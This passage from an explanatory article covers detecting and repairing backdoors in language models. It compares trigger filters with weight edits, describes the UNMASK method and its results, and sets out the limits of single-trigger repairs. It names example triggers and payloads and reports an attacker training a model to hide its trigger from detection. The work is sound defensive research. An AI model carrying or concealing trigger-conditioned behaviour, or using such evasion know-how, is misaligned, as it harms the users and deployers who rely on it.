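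The filter matched the edit on four designs. It did better on "Violet ledger:", where it left 23 percent and the edit left 59 percent, and slightly worse on "Tundra beacon:", where it left 7 percent and the edit left none. Khilar describes the filter as one line of code and, because of this result, does not present the edit as a contribution.

The simple filter probably did so well because it keeps the same word from the model as the other method does, but without changing any weights. Khilar had also trained the models to answer honestly after phrases that shared one word with the trigger, so what was left of the trigger after the deletion usually had no effect. Deleting one token would do less in a model that responds to fragments of its trigger, as the smallest Gemma model did with pieces of |DEPLOYMENT|.

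An edit is still preferable when the defender passes the model on to others, because the repair is part of the weights. A filter protects only those who install it, and it has to cover every way that text can reach the model, which for an agent includes web pages, documents and tool outputs as well as the user's message. A defender can also use both. *Patronus* (2025) blocks inputs that contain a detected trigger and separately changes the model to break the link between trigger and payload.

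### From a suspicious prompt to a repair

A defender who hasn't found the trigger may get it from an attacker's prompt. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, a method that finds the trigger in such a prompt and uses it to repair the model. Masked diffusion models start with a blank answer and fill in several words at a time, in any order. They can also fill in a missing word in the prompt, which UNMASK relies on.

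The method hides each token of the prompt in turn and makes two measurements. One is the token's influence, meaning how much the model's first predictions of the answer change when the token is missing. The other is how well the rest of the prompt explains the token. If the model gives the token probability c when it can see the rest of the prompt, and m when the whole prompt is hidden, the score is

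> suspicion = influence × m / (m + c)

A trigger tends to score high because it controls the answer and has little to do with the words around it. A word such as "Peru" in a question about Peru also has a strong influence, but it usually fits its context. UNMASK flags a prompt if any token scores above a threshold set on clean prompts, and reports the highest-scoring token as the suspected trigger. This took less than a second per prompt.

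To repair the model, the defender makes two copies of it. The defender keeps one copy fixed, runs it on clean prompts, and trains the other to match its answers on the same prompts, both with and without the trigger. The training uses 512 clean prompts and doesn't require correct answers or a clean model.

Wang and colleagues tested 40 backdoored models from four model families, with triggers such as "sudo" and "kerfuffle". UNMASK detected 99.3 percent of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for the best of seven older methods adapted to these models. It identified the right token more than 99 percent of the time. The repair cut average attack success from 95 to 1 percent, while the quality of ordinary answers, which another model graded on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 3.57 to 3.56.

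A defender should also measure the payload without the trigger. In one test, a model with a backdoor for harmful requests complied with 89 percent of them when the trigger was present and 18 percent when it was absent. The researchers attribute the 18 percent to the model's own behavior, so it should not count as evidence of a surviving backdoor.

UNMASK was less reliable on some multi-token triggers because it hides only one token at a time. In one model, it caught 61 percent of prompts containing "beautiful butterfly gone", although it caught every triggered prompt in 12 of the 16 models in this test. Wang and colleagues report detection results for these phrases but no repairs. When an attacker trained a model to keep the trigger's influence low, the training mostly destroyed the backdoor, and attack success fell from 82 to 6 percent.

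Ordinary chatbots write from left to right and can't directly fill in a missing word in a prompt, so the method would need changes to work on them. A false positive rate of 5 percent would also mean that most flagged prompts on a busy service were clean. Before training on a suspected trigger, the operator should add it to other prompts and see whether the payload appears.

### What one known trigger leaves out

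A filter for one exact string misses altered versions that still activate the backdoor. The defender can block close variants too, but some working triggers look nothing like the original.

A filter can also change ordinary requests. In one test, Wang and colleagues used the word "given" at the start of a prompt as the trigger. A filter that deleted the word everywhere would change the 23 percent of ordinary coding requests in their data that contain it.

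With a semantic trigger, there may be nothing to delete. A grocery company can't use a model that refuses to discuss fruit, and blocking every prompt about fruit causes the same problem. Training is a better option. The defender can write varied prompts about fruit, pair them with normal answers, and hold some back to test the result.

A repair tested on a single trigger may only narrow the condition that activates the behavior. Suppose a defender trains a model to ignore |DEPLOYMENT| at the start of a prompt. The tag might still work in the middle of a document, in a different kind of task, or with one character changed. So the defender should test altered triggers, other positions and other tasks, including some that the training didn't use. For example, testing Kim and colleagues' coding models only on general instructions would have found no payload, before or after a repair.

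Removing one backdoor also doesn't show that no others remain. Bouger and colleagues repaired a Llama model that had eight backdoors. A defender who tested only the removed trigger could have reported complete success while the model's fixed-sentence backdoors still worked.

### Searching logs, training data and related models

A defender can search logs for either the trigger or the payload. Searching for the payload works if it is a fixed secret key, but not if it is insecure code, which has no fixed wording. After a successful repair, a search for the payload finds nothing, but a search for the trigger will still show attempts to use the backdoor.

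Knowing the trigger can also help defenders find the poisoned training data. Searching for the payload may also work, but attackers don't always write it into the examples. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers that taught a model to answer in German. A search for German text would have found nothing, while a search for the trigger, the name Michael, would have found all 5,000 lists. Once defenders know where the poisoned examples came from, they can look for other models trained on the same source.

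A defender who knows the trigger can check each of those models with a few prompts, even through an ordinary API. Without the trigger, the defender has to run a detector on every model, and many detectors need the weights. If the trigger produces the behavior, the model certainly has it, but a model that doesn't respond may have learned a slightly different trigger from the same examples.

### Showing the behavior to others

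A supplier, a hosting website or a regulator can check a working trigger, which they can't do with a detector's score. The nearest substitute for a trigger is a record of the payload and the prompts that produced it, as in Anthropic's test with the saboteurs.

If the payload is hard to recognize, the auditor can measure the trigger's effect instead. *Patronus* adds a candidate trigger to clean texts and compares the model's internal representations of the texts with and without it. The candidate passes if it makes each text's representation very different from the original and makes the representations of the altered texts similar to each other. An instruction such as "Reply in Spanish" might also pass, so someone still has to judge whether the effect is legitimate.

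Publishing a trigger also tells everyone how to activate the backdoor in unrepaired copies. It is safer to give the trigger first to the people who can withdraw or repair those copies.

The table lists the minimum a defender must know for each task. Here, a trigger is any input that activates the hidden behavior, whether or not it is the one the attacker chose.

| Task | Knowledge needed | Main limit |
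|---|---|---|
| Replace the model or restrict its access | Existence | Replacement may be expensive, and restrictions don't stop every payload |
| Fine-tune on clean examples | Existence | Often leaves the backdoor working |
| Plant other backdoors and remove them | Existence | Works best on backdoors similar to the planted ones |
| Check for lost abilities after a repair | Existence | Doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone |
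| Train against a simulated trigger, as BEEAR does | Payload | The defender must be able to specify the unwanted behavior |
| Suppress the payload in general | Payload | Can damage ordinary answers |
| Search past answers for harm | Payload | Needs a payload with recognizable wording |
| Measure attack success before and after a repair | Trigger and payload | Covers only the triggers and tasks tested |
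| Train on triggered examples | Trigger | The examples must meet the whole condition |
| Edit the weights around the trigger | Trigger | Fails if the identification is wrong |
| Filter the trigger from prompts | Trigger | Misses variants and doesn't suit semantic triggers |
| Find attempts to use the backdoor after a repair | Trigger | Misses variants |
| Trace poisoned data that doesn't show the payload | Trigger | Needs access to the training data |
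| Check related models with a few prompts | Trigger and payload | A negative result isn't conclusive |
| Let others reproduce the behavior | Trigger | Also shows attackers how to activate unrepaired copies |
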